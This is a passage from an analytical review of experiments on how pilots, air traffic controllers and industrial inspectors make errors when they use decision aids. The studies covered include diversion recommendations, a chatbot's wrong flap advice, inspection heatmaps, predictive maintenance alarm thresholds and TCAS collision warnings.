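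Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be a better choice than command displays in high-risk work unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable aid. In an emergency such as an imminent stall, however, a pilot who has to respond immediately may do better with a command, even if some commands are wrong.

A decision aid's accuracy also varies from moment to moment. In *Supporting trust calibration*, a later icing experiment with 30 instructor pilots, those who saw a continually updated estimate of the aid's confidence had significantly fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability.

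### Choosing where to land

A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned one, for example because an engine has failed or a passenger is ill. The crew has to compare runways, weather, fuel and distance for many airports, using several tools that do not work together, and there is often no single right choice.

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, asked 32 professional pilots from four German airlines to make such decisions in a simulated Airbus A320. The pilots had a median of 2,500 flying hours, and all but two were first officers. A tablet beside the simulator listed the surrounding airports in a table. The researchers assigned eight pilots to each of four versions:

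- With no AI, the table contained only the facts, and pilots opened it after the emergency began.
- With recommendations, pilots also opened it after the emergency began. It then ranked the airports and marked up to three as the best.
- With continuous hints, the table was available throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red. It never recommended an airport.
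- The combined version gave hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The "AI" was a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, not a model that had learned from data. It scored each airport as a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + …

Each *s* is an airport's score on one criterion, such as crosswind or remaining fuel, and each *w* is that criterion's weight. Failing a criterion lowered the score by more than exceeding the criterion raised it. Pilots could change the criteria, for example by relaxing a limit they thought unimportant, and see whether the ranking changed. With so many criteria, they would still have found it hard to work out why one airport ranked above another.

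Each pilot faced three scenarios. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and the system sensibly recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The researchers expected pilots to dislike the recommended airport, Casablanca, because four pilots they had consulted beforehand preferred to stay in Europe. But Casablanca was about ten minutes closer than Faro in Portugal, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose it, including seven of the eight who had no AI. The scenario therefore did not test how pilots respond to advice they disagree with.

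The third scenario did test poor advice. Hamburg airport closed about an hour before the aircraft was due to land, and the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. It did not account for the many other flights to Hamburg that would also divert to Hanover and fill it up, as happened in the real event behind the scenario. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table. They counted any pilot who chose Hanover without considering the traffic as over-relying.

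The table shows how many pilots did so, how many rejected Hanover because of the traffic, and how much faster each group with AI decided in the engine-failure scenario than the group without it.

| Aid | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic | Average time saved after engine failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | n/a |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 85 seconds |
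| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Only the increase with recommendations alone, from one pilot to six, was statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues report *p* = 0.02 from a test for an increase only. A test for a difference in either direction gives about 0.04, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The experiment provides even less evidence that hints are safer than recommendations, because a difference of six pilots versus four, or six versus three, could easily be due to chance.

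The results differ slightly when measured by how many pilots thought about the traffic. Three of the eight pilots without AI did not mention it as a reason, including two who avoided Hanover only because Berlin was closer. By this measure, pilots with both kinds of support did as well as those with none. Two pilots in the recommendations group thought about the traffic, and both were among the three who had ignored the advice and started from their own options.

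It is harder to say why four pilots with hints chose Hanover, since the system never recommended it to them. One possible cause is the highlights, which marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots without AI saw the same information in plain text and dismissed it as unimportant. Pilots with highlights also judged the runways safe, but many found the red hard to ignore. One said he or she had considered Hanover because red "doesn't look so good". A hint can thus discourage pilots from choosing an option even though it recommends nothing. The airline's wishes may also have contributed, because pilots who asked were told that Hanover, Berlin and Düsseldorf were all acceptable to the company.

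Pilots given only recommendations were also not the fastest to decide. After the engine failure, all three AI groups decided faster than the group without AI, though the difference was borderline for recommendations alone (*p* = 0.066). In the heart-attack scenario, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, which was also borderline (*p* = 0.073). Pilots without AI were about as fast in this scenario as those with only one kind of support, since checking the nearest airport takes little time. When Hamburg closed, pilots had no time pressure and the groups did not differ in speed.

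Zhang and colleagues explain these times by the direction in which pilots reasoned. Many airlines teach pilots to make decisions using a sequence called FOR-DEC (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check). A recommendation belongs near the end of that sequence, so a pilot who starts from it has to work backwards to check whether it makes sense. Pilots with continuous hints had often prepared a plan before the emergency, such as "if something urgent happens, we go to Casablanca", and could quickly accept a recommendation that matched it. The researchers started the clock when a pilot opened the table or switched it to emergency mode, so they did not count the time spent preparing, though moving that work from an emergency to a quiet part of the flight is still a benefit.

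Such preparation did not always help. Pilots needed several minutes to deal with the failed engine, and by then the aircraft had moved far enough for them to reassess their options. In the Hamburg scenario, they had prepared for the wrong problem, an urgent landing.

In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said that the most useful feature was having so much information in one place, which even the version without AI provided. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Pilots' questions about the system were mostly practical, such as whether "time to destination" included the approach. Only a few pilots asked how the system weighted its criteria.

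Each pilot flew alone, but an airliner normally has two pilots. A second pilot might have mentioned the traffic, or might have trusted the same recommendation. The pilots also did not have to fly to the airport they chose. On a real flight, a controller would probably have warned them about Hanover, so the failure to consider traffic would more likely have caused a delay than an accident.

### Recreated accidents and a wrong answer about flaps

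A pilot has to notice that there is something to ask before a chatbot can answer. *A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with a system that offered help without being asked. In two scenarios based on real accidents, 23 pilots, most of them private rather than airline pilots, flew a Beech G36, a small single-engined aircraft, from the mountain airport of Telluride in Colorado.

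The automatic system, LISA, read the same basic information as the pilot, including speed, position, bank angle and engine speed. It used rules and machine learning to compare the state of the aircraft with reports of past accidents and near-accidents, and gave short spoken and written warnings. One warned against a dangerous runway, and others reminded the pilot to set the flaps or watch the airspeed. LISA resembled the terrain and collision warning systems that airliners already carry, but covered a wider range of problems.

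The other group could use Claude 3 Opus, a language model that Anthropic released in early 2024. The researchers connected it to a searchable library of aircraft manuals, aviation documents and instructional videos, and told it which aircraft and airports the flight involved. Pilots could ask it questions by typing or speaking, but did not have to use it.

In both scenarios the aircraft carried its maximum weight and the temperature was 39°C. Hot, thin air reduces engine power and lift, so the aircraft would perform as if it were at about 14,000 feet. In the first scenario the engine also had a partial failure. The only visible sign was that the engine ran at 2,500 revolutions per minute during take-off instead of 2,650 to 2,700. Pilots passed if they abandoned the take-off. All the pilots with the chatbot continued and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA passed.

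In the second scenario the engine worked properly, but the wind made it tempting to use a runway that led into a steep-sided canyon. Pilots also had to take off with the flaps up. Flaps are panels on the back of the wing that add lift at low speed but also drag. Most pilots would not expect to take off without them, but the aircraft's 419-page handbook required it in these conditions. Pilots passed if they climbed to 14,500 feet in either of two attempts. Everyone who had LISA passed, compared with 36% of the chatbot group.

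In the second scenario, only two of the eleven pilots in the chatbot group used the chatbot, and it gave both of them wrong information about the flaps. Extending the flaps a little improves take-off on most training aircraft, and the chatbot applied this general rule to the G36 even though its library contained the correct manual. The wrong setting reduced the aircraft's performance, and both pilots lost control and crashed.

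This was a commission error, an action based on wrong advice. Arnold and colleagues argue that the chatbot made things worse by reassuring pilots who had doubts. That is plausible, but pilots often made the same mistake without it. The 36% who succeeded must be four of the eleven pilots, and none of them used the chatbot, so five of the nine non-users also failed. At that failure rate, there would be about a 31% chance of both chatbot users failing even without its answer. The experiment shows a realistic way for a wrong answer to contribute to a crash, but two cases are too few to estimate how much it adds to the risk.

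Because so few pilots used the chatbot, the second scenario mostly compared automatic warnings with no assistance. There was no group without AI, so it is unclear whether pilots who had the chatbot did better or worse than they would have done alone. In the first scenario, LISA's main advantage may have been its connection to the instruments, because a pilot who has not noticed that the engine is turning too slowly has no reason to ask even a good chatbot about it.

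The paper does not give the size of the LISA group. Eleven pilots had the chatbot, which leaves twelve, but 80% of twelve is not a whole number, so the 80% figure probably excludes some of them. Arnold and colleagues reported results only for pilots who agreed to fly, though they considered refusal safe. If LISA or the chatbot persuaded anyone to stay on the ground, the results leave out one of the best decisions a pilot could have made. Chance probably doesn't explain the result in the first scenario, however. Even if only five pilots had LISA and four of them passed, a result that extreme would occur by chance about once in 360 experiments.

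The study's setup also limits how far the result applies. The simulator was a consumer program, Microsoft Flight Simulator 2020, with desk-mounted controls that gave pilots none of the physical sensations of flight. Both scenarios took place at the same airport, and the researchers observed that the scenarios were trivial to solve for a pilot with the right information, which LISA supplied. The paper reports no trial in which LISA gave wrong warnings or repeated false alarms.

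Language models have improved greatly since 2024, but they still have the weakness behind the flap answer. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested AI agents on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, using the handbooks for specific aircraft. The agents still missed steps across repeated runs and applied general knowledge where an aircraft required something different. The benchmark did not test pilots working with the agents.

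### Advice to air traffic controllers

Controllers keep aircraft apart by a set distance, typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically in airspace between airports. When two aircraft are on course to come closer than that, controllers call it a conflict. A decision aid can only predict the conflict, or it can also recommend which aircraft should turn, climb or change speed.

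Controllers can come to depend on an aid that predicts conflicts, just as pilots can depend on a faulty icing display. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts in a simulation where pilots chose their own routes. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and reported a lower workload. When it was unreliable, they detected a particular conflict better without it. Missing a problem because an aid did not report it is an omission error, which Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied in the 1990s in their research on automation bias. A controller who expects the aid to find conflicts has less reason to keep comparing every pair of aircraft.

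Controllers may also reject recommendations that would work, because most conflicts have several good solutions. If two aircraft are flying at the same height on crossing paths, one controller might turn the second aircraft to pass behind the first, and another might have it climb 1,000 feet. A controller who habitually turns aircraft may reject advice to climb.

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016), in *Strategic Conformance*, tested whether controllers accept advice more readily when it matches their own way of solving problems. Sixteen controllers resolved conflicts in a simulator, then later faced disguised versions of the same conflicts with recommendations they believed came from software. Some recommendations copied the controller's own earlier solution, and others used a colleague's different solution. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more strongly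 and responded to them faster. However, they did not always accept their own solutions, so a personalised aid cannot assume that a controller will want the same solution every time.

The experiment measured acceptance, agreement and response time, not errors. A colleague's solution could also resolve the conflict, so rejecting it was a matter of preference and did not necessarily reduce safety. Matching an aid to a controller's style should reduce under-reliance, but it could increase over-reliance if controllers check familiar-looking advice less carefully. Such an aid would also copy the controller's bad habits and be less likely to suggest something the controller had overlooked. An experiment would have to include unsafe recommendations in the controller's own style to find out whether these risks outweigh the benefit.

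### New cockpit assistants and what their trials measure

Several groups are now testing assistants that read live flight data or search manuals. Stanford University engineers built one that connects a language model to a flight simulator. It combines the state of the aircraft and the weather with passages from manuals and regulations, and then recommends what to do (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025, *LeRAAT*). It is closer to LISA than to the chatbot in the Telluride experiment because it receives data on what the aircraft is doing, but it uses a language model to write its advice.

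The same laboratory has tested an assistant in flight with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Cassidy Beach reports in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* that 24 pilots flew a Learjet 25 through two custom scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it. The assistant ran on an iPad and searched manuals and checklists for passages relevant to a problem such as a warning light. The team aimed to measure workload, decision-making and pilots' ability to diagnose faults that are hard to interpret, and was still analysing the results when the article appeared. Because the researchers know which faults they set up, they could calculate an error rate from the pilots' diagnoses. Readers will need to know the order of the flights to allow for the effect of practice on that rate.

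The German Aerospace Centre (DLR) tested an assistant for pilots, AIR-DA, as part of the EU-funded JARVIS project. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes a simulator study with 21 commercial pilots in September and October 2025. Each pilot completed three phases of flight both with and without the assistant. AIR-DA followed the radio conversation and helped with air traffic control instructions during taxiing and take-off, supported decisions in cruise, and helped prepare for arrival and landing.

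The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their decisions about how to continue the flight, and studied workload, situation awareness and trust. The article gives no results. DLR also wants to know whether such an assistant could support a single pilot for part or all of a flight. That question is more demanding than whether it helps a crew of two, because a lone pilot has nobody else in the cockpit to question bad advice. The pilot's own error rate when the assistant is wrong therefore matters more, and a study of trust and workload cannot measure that rate.

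DLR has separately developed an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for choosing an airport in an emergency. *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit* (Djartov and Würfel, 2025) reports that pilots found it helpful and were open to more AI in the cockpit. The Telluride experiment gives a reason to be careful with such opinions. Some pilots there gave the chatbot a middling score because they had barely used it and did not want to offend the researchers. One inexperienced pilot ignored LISA's warnings, then blamed it for failing to prevent the accidents and gave it the lowest score.

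The studies differ both in what they recorded and in whether pilots or controllers ever received wrong or poor advice.

| Study | Evidence about errors | Other measures | Wrong or poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layton and colleagues | Poor routes chosen | Routes and information explored | On one of four flights |
| Sarter and Schroeder | Stalls and handling of ice | None discussed here | 30% of the time |
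| Zhang and colleagues | Traffic overlooked when choosing an airport | Decision time, opinions | In one of three scenarios |
| Arnold and colleagues | Failed take-offs and crashes | Ratings of helpfulness | Unplanned, to two pilots |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | Conflicts missed | Workload | In one of two experiments |
| Westin and colleagues | None | Acceptance, agreement, response time | Not tested |
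| Beach, on the Air Force flights | Fault diagnosis, results pending | Workload, decision-making | Not reported |
| CORDIS, on JARVIS | None reported | Attention, decisions, workload, awareness, trust | Not reported |
| Djartov and Würfel | None reported | Opinions | Not reported |

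## Do decision aids reduce errors in inspection and maintenance?

Inspectors miss fewer defects when software shows them where to look, provided it points to the right place. This is the best-measured result in inspection and maintenance. For software that predicts breakdowns or guides repairs, companies often report its accuracy, the time it saves or how often it is used, none of which measures how often workers make errors.

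### Slow decisions and late feedback

A pilot choosing where to divert has minutes, and usually learns the same day whether the choice was sound. A technician deciding whether to replace a bearing may have a whole afternoon to repeat a measurement or ask a colleague, but may not see the result of the decision for months. A turbine blade that an inspector passes with a small crack may fail next year or last until the next overhaul. If the inspector rejects a sound blade, it is scrapped, and usually nobody discovers the error.

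Four kinds of error matter here:

- a missed defect, when an inspector passes a faulty part
- a needless replacement, when someone scraps or replaces a sound part
- a wrong diagnosis, when a technician blames the wrong component
- a skipped step, such as not tightening a fitting after a repair.

A decision aid can reduce one type of inspection error while increasing another. An inspector who rejects every part misses no defects but also rejects every good part, so a useful study has to report both missed defects and false rejections.

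Inspectors working without decision aids vary widely in how well they find cracks. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) describes an online test in which inspectors looked for cracks in 150 ultrasonic images. The best could reliably find cracks as small as about 1 mm, with fewer than 20 false calls. The weakest could reliably find cracks only once they reached 3.5 to 4 mm, and some inspectors made more than 180 false calls.

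### Scores and heatmaps at a Siemens factory

The main experiment with working inspectors took place in 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, asked workers to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and the software's quality score, from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the software could be wrong. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay that is bright where the board differs from normal ones.

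The software was trained only on images of defect-free boards. It measured how closely each new image resembled them, so it could flag kinds of defect it had not been trained on. With a cut-off of 90, it misclassified five boards, passing two defective ones and rejecting three good ones.

The table compares the two groups with the software alone. The paper does not report the workers' false rejections, but they can be calculated from the other averages, because balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of defects caught and the share of good boards approved.

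| Error | Score only (22 workers) | Score and heatmap (26 workers) | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards approved | 18.0% | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Good boards rejected | 4.8% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Right advice overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% | n/a |
| Wrong advice followed | 13.6% | 3.1% | n/a |

Workers with heatmaps made far fewer errors of both kinds than workers who saw only a score, and took no longer, at about five seconds a board. The score-only group did worse than the software would have done alone, while 73% of the heatmap group did better than the software.

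Heatmaps helped mostly by reducing under-reliance, where workers overrule a correct score. The average worker with only a score made about 13 errors, nearly all on boards where the score was right. Workers who also had heatmaps made about ten fewer errors on average, and only half an error of that reduction was on the five boards with wrong scores. Even with heatmaps, the software had flagged nearly all the defects that workers missed. A factory could catch many of these by rechecking any board that the software flagged but a worker approved.

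The heatmap shows workers where to look, which the score does not, although Senoner and colleagues say it contains no more information than the score "from an AI perspective". A missing component might barely change the score for the whole board but still produce a bright spot. The experiment therefore tests the effect of telling workers where to look as much as the effect of explaining the software's reasoning.

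The result is fairly robust but has some weaknesses. The researchers excluded one worker in the heatmap group for very poor performance, under a rule set in advance. With that worker included, the gain in defects caught falls from 11 percentage points to 8.6 and is no longer statistically significant, although the gain in balanced accuracy still is. Defects were also more common than in normal production, and five wrong scores are too few to show how workers respond to all the ways the software can fail.

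The factory experiment had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the score alone helped or hurt. Senoner and colleagues included one when they repeated the task online with 430 people who were not inspectors. The group working unaided missed 46% of the defects, the group with the score missed 34%, and the group with both the score and the heatmap missed 22%. The software alone did better than all three groups.

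The result was less favourable in a parallel experiment with 113 radiologists, where those who saw heatmaps on chest X-rays overruled 51% of the software's wrong scores and those who saw only the scores overruled 58%. A likely reason is that factory workers can compare a highlighted area with the same area on a defect-free board, whereas healthy lungs differ between patients. If so, heatmaps help people catch the software's errors only when they can judge the highlighted area for themselves.

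### When the highlight is in the wrong place

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) deliberately tested wrong highlights. In the second of its two laboratory experiments, 30 people had five seconds to look for a fractured chocolate bar in each picture of a mould holding 81 bars. Before each picture, a message announced whether the software had found a fault. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers wrote the messages and placed the boxes by hand, which let them control each kind of mistake.

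| What the software did | Share of moulds | Errors without box | Errors with box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the fault and marked the right bar | 47% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported the fault but marked the wrong bar | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed the fault | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Reported a fault in a sound mould | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Correctly passed a sound mould | 23% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

No boxes appeared when the software reported no fault. Only the differences in the top two rows were statistically significant. In this mix of cases, people's overall error rate fell from 24.3% to 12.5% when they had the boxes. But over 80% of the remaining errors were on the 20% of moulds where the software missed the fault or marked the wrong bar.

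When the box was on the wrong bar, the message "chocolate is faulty" was still correct. People checked the marked bar, saw that it was intact and often concluded that the whole mould was fine. Eye tracking supports this account, since people looked at the real fault on 54% of these moulds with the box and on 75% without it. They relied too much on the box and so rejected a correct verdict, which looks like under-reliance if only their final answer is considered.

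The participants were volunteers from a university pool, and two-thirds of the moulds were faulty. In a factory where faults are rare and the boxes are nearly always right, inspectors might search the rest of the picture even less.

It therefore matters how often real heatmaps mislead. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found that the great majority of papers on industrial inspection present heatmaps as pictures that seem to highlight the right region, without testing whether the highlighted pixels drive the model's prediction. A factory cannot estimate from a few hand-picked pictures how often the highlights will be misplaced.

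### Newer factory and aircraft studies

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) has a circuit-board example with the same 0 to 100 score and cut-off of 90 as the Siemens experiment, and adds an explanation of the heatmap written by a language model. It measures how well people feel they understand the heatmap and how much they trust it, rather than their errors. People can trust an aid more without performing better with it. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), people judged whether software had aligned medical images correctly. They were right 55% of the time unaided, 71% with AI advice and 68% with advice and an explanation, yet they rated the explained version higher for trust and helpfulness.

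*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes an inspection station on a working assembly line for extractor hoods. Operators looked at the component 82% less often with the station, which the paper takes as a sign of lower visual workload. But the software that detects surface defects was only about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false alarms. An operator who looks at the component less often has fewer chances to notice that the software is wrong. Several operators said they felt less engaged when robots took over part of the task, and some were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI.

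An aircraft or engine inspector searches a part for anomalies and then decides whether it is fit for service. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021) describes these two tasks for engine components. Highlighting an anomaly mainly helps with the search, so an inspector who sees a scratch at once can still misjudge whether it is within limits.

Many tests in aviation compare people with machines and don't test inspectors who use the machines. *J-DDL* (2025) reports that a system of cameras and 3D scanners detected 87 defects on a fighter aircraft in 28 minutes, while one experienced inspector found 31 in 3.1 hours. But a count of detections can include false alarms, and one inspector is too few to represent the profession. The earlier *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection of Aero Engine Blades* found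 that operators outperformed inspection software on screen-based tasks.

Aust and Donskoy (2025), who both work for the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, found in *Enhancing Aircraft Engine Part Inspection Using a Handheld 3D Scanner* that a scanner cut direct labour time by 75%. They also credit the scanner with eliminating the human error associated with traditional methods. A scanner can remove errors in reading a gauge, but someone may still scan the wrong part or overlook a damaged area, and those errors need counting too.

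Dalilian and Nembhard (2024) come closer to the right comparison in *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*. Their participants inspected a simulated bridge using a drone, either unaided or with AI that was 80% accurate. The researchers identified patterns of gaze and scanning associated with missing important information in each condition. These patterns could help in training inspectors and identifying who misses defects, but they don't measure how many missed defects the AI prevents.

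### When inspectors see only part of the data

In ultrasonic testing, an inspector looks for flaws inside metal by reading echoes, and most of the data show nothing of interest. *AI-Assisted Analysis of Ultrasonic Inspections*, a 2022 brief from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), describes software that selects suspicious regions for a qualified inspector to judge. The software is meant to prevent errors caused by fatigue and wandering attention.

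The software's main trial covered 78 tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel at an American nuclear plant. It flagged about 2% of the data, which cut the length of record to review from 7 km to 141 m. Analysts working from the flagged regions reached the same results as the plant's usual inspection contractor, who independently examined all the data. In an earlier test on data from the previous shutdown, the analysts took four hours with the software, compared with an estimated nearly three days without it.

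Another test addressed human error more directly. Inspectors at an American plant had missed or misjudged flaws in several successive examinations. The software flagged 13% of the data from those examinations, including every flawed region. An inspector using it would have had another chance to find the flaws, but would still have had to recognise them.

The danger in this design is that inspectors never see the flaws the software fails to flag. Suppose an inspector who reads all the data misses 10% of flaws, but one who reads only the flagged regions misses 3% of the flaws there because there is less to read. The total missed with the software is then about 8% if it fails to flag 5% of flaws, and about 11% if it fails to flag 8%. In this example, the software reduces missed flaws only if it fails to flag less than about 7% of them.

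EPRI recognises the problem and proposes requiring the software to flag every flaw in a qualification test before inspectors may rely on it. The software flagged every flaw in a trial version of that test, which used more than five times the usual amount of data. This is good evidence that it can detect the kinds of flaw in the test, but weaker evidence that it can detect unusual ones. *Human-in-the-Loop*, an analysis of decision-making in AI-supported testing, notes that the ultimate responsibility remains with the human, so an inspector who reviews 2% of the data would be responsible for all of it.

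People also misuse advice when they can see all the data. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) gave participants an automated aid for finding and sizing flaws. They accepted some of its errors and rejected some of its correct information, which made the sizing less reliable overall. Telling people that the aid was highly reliable did not change how well they thought it performed. Bertović attributes the accepted errors partly to too little checking, and suggests that participants who rejected correct information may have misunderstood the task.

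### Turning sensor readings into a maintenance date

Predictive maintenance software estimates when a machine will fail, so that a planner can schedule the repair beforehand. A simple version for a pump bearing follows a single reading, such as vibration. Suppose the vibration is 4 mm/s, it is growing by 5% a week, and the company treats 7.1 mm/s as the limit. The estimated remaining life is:

ln(7.1 / 4) / ln(1.05) ≈ 12 weeks

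The bearing has only seven or eight weeks left if the true growth rate is 8%, but about 19 if it is 3%. A small uncertainty about the trend therefore makes the date very uncertain, and the planner cannot see this on a screen that displays only "12 weeks".

Other software estimates the probability that a working machine will fail within a fixed period, such as the next month. Engineers train a model on records of machines that failed and machines that kept running, and the model finds combinations of vibration, temperature, load and age that preceded failures. Someone has to choose the probability at which the software raises an alarm.

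Suppose a hypothetical company has 1,000 pumps, of which 20 will fail next month unless someone replaces their bearings. Replacing a pump's bearings costs $2,000, and a failure costs $50,000.

| Alarm threshold | Failures predicted | Failures missed | False alarms | Total cost if planners act on every alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% probability | 12 | 8 | 10 | $444,000 |
| 5% probability | 18 | 2 | 80 | $296,000 |

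The lower threshold leads to 76 more replacements, which cost $152,000 and prevent six failures that would have cost $300,000. If the probabilities are accurate, replacement pays whenever the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of a failure is greater than the cost of replacement, which here means any probability above 4%.

But the calculation assumes that planners act on every alarm. At the 5% threshold, 80 of the 98 alarms are false, and a planner who notices this might reasonably start to ignore half the alarms. If they choose which ones at random, they will prevent only nine failures, 11 pumps will fail, and the total cost will be $648,000. The company would have done better with the 30% threshold and a planner who acted on every alarm. The best threshold therefore depends on how planners respond to the alarms, which a test of the model on old data cannot measure.

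When an estimate of a bearing's remaining life is too short, technicians may replace the bearing needlessly. This error is less obvious than a breakdown caused by an estimate that is too long, because nobody can observe when the replaced bearing would have failed. A company may therefore record a needless replacement as a successful prediction. Technicians can reduce this problem by examining the bearings they remove and recording the wear.

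An experiment on these decisions would give planners realistic estimates of when parts will fail, including some that are badly wrong, and count the failures the planners allow and the sound parts they replace. Average error in days, a common way to grade the software, does not measure either.

### Repair instructions and troubleshooting assistants

Augmented-reality guidance displays instructions over the technician's view of the machine, through a headset or a tablet. It might mark the next bolt, show the correct torque and wait for confirmation before moving on. This should mainly prevent slips and lapses, such as loosening the wrong one of two identical fittings or forgetting a washer. It cannot correct a wrong diagnosis, and would still guide the technician through replacing a healthy part. If the overlay drifts by a few centimetres, it could also mark the wrong fitting, with the same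 danger as the misplaced box on the chocolate mould.

Assistants based on language models help more with diagnosis. A technician describes a symptom, and the assistant searches manuals and past repair records, then suggests likely causes and checks. An assistant with access to the right manual can still give a wrong answer, as the chatbot's advice about flaps showed. A technician has more time to check the manual than a pilot does during take-off, but only a trial can establish whether technicians do so.

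In the news item *AI at work*, the American Nuclear Society reports thousands of documented uses of AI tools at the nuclear operator Southern Nuclear, where they help planners, engineers and technicians prepare and carry out maintenance. It lists greater efficiency, awareness of risk and better-informed decisions as benefits. *Barriers and Facilitators to Integrating AI and XR Technologies for Aircraft Inspection* (2025) examines what helps and hinders the adoption of AI and extended reality, which includes augmented reality. The number of uses and the ease of adoption don't show whether technicians skip fewer steps or replace fewer healthy parts.

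Researchers could measure those errors fairly easily in a workshop. They could put known faults into several machines, have the assistant suggest the wrong component for some of them, and record which parts technicians replace and which steps they leave out. A completed checklist would not be enough, because in the formaldehyde-plant experiment people accepted correct advice and still left out crucial steps.

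### Is a second inspection still independent?

Many organisations have a second person check safety-critical work. If two inspectors each miss 10% of defects, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of defects will get past both. When both see the same AI output, their misses become related, because if the output leads one inspector to miss a defect, it tends to lead the other to miss it too.

The results from Müller and colleagues allow an estimate of this effect. With the boxes, a person missed about 17% of the faulty bars. If two such inspectors made errors independently, both would miss 2.9% of the faulty bars. But errors were concentrated on the moulds where the software was wrong. Multiplying the two inspectors' error rates separately for each kind of software output, and then averaging, gives 8.3%, almost three times as much.

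Suppose the second inspector sees the software's message but no box. Alone, that person would miss about 34% of the faults, twice as many as the first inspector. If the two work separately and a mould fails when either of them rejects it, together they would miss 6.1%, fewer than two inspectors who both have the box. A weaker inspector can therefore be the better second check if they tend to miss different faults from the first.

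In practice, a second inspector often sees the first one's conclusions, but this does not always make the second inspector careless. In another experiment, Bertović gave 55 people inspection results that supposedly came from a colleague and contained planted errors. The checkers found more flaws and made fewer false calls than the colleague, but made just as many sizing errors. Bertović suggests that they compensated because the colleague's work was visibly poor. People checking software that is right 98% of the time would not see frequent errors that might alert them in the same way.

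An organisation can keep the second check separate by having the inspector record a judgement before seeing the software's output. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* offers some evidence for this arrangement. It cites AI support for detecting bleeding in the brain that performed best as a second reader alongside radiologists.

The nuclear industry could lose this separation unintentionally. EPRI suggests that power companies use its software to check the work of their inspection contractors, because company staff rarely have time to review all the data. As long as the contractors read the full record without the software, this adds a largely independent check. If the contractors later adopt the same software, both sides will review the same 2% of the data and miss any flaw in the rest.

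## What do accidents and operating records show?

Pilots have received instructions from computers in emergencies for decades, so aviation has the longest record of such advice in use. Its collision-warning system, TCAS, has probably made flying much safer, but the best estimates of its effect come from simulated traffic. European radar records suggest that crews correctly follow little more than half of its instructions. No comparable records seem to exist for AI advice in industry, where companies have mostly reported tests of the software.

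### How the warnings work

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last defence when controllers and pilots have let two aircraft come too close. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, altitude and time to closest approach. At cruising altitude, crews hear "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the closest approach. If the danger remains, they hear an instruction such as "climb, climb" about 35 seconds before it. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of a collision near Überlingen, gives these thresholds. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

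On most aircraft, a pilot then flies the manoeuvre by hand. The designers assume that the pilot starts within five seconds and, for a climb or descent, reaches 1,500 feet per minute. This is level 4 on the ten-level scale of automation, but crews have much less discretion than an operator reading a diagnosis, because the rules require them to follow the instruction.

Terrain-warning systems alert pilots when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground. The earliest versions measured height above the ground by radio and raised an alarm when it was shrinking too quickly. Newer ones also compare the aircraft's position with a stored map, so they can warn of a mountain ahead. The most urgent warning is a command to pull up. These accidents became much rarer after airlines fitted the equipment, but navigation, radar coverage and crew training improved over the same period, so a before-and-after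 comparison cannot show how many crashes the warnings prevented.

Terrain warnings can also interfere with TCAS. A terrain warning takes priority, so it cancels any TCAS instruction and blocks new ones until ten seconds after the warning ends. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, warns in its *ACAS Guide* (2025) that jamming or faking satellite navigation signals can set off terrain warnings in aircraft cruising far above any mountain. These false warnings also block TCAS instructions.

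### Estimating the effect on collision risk

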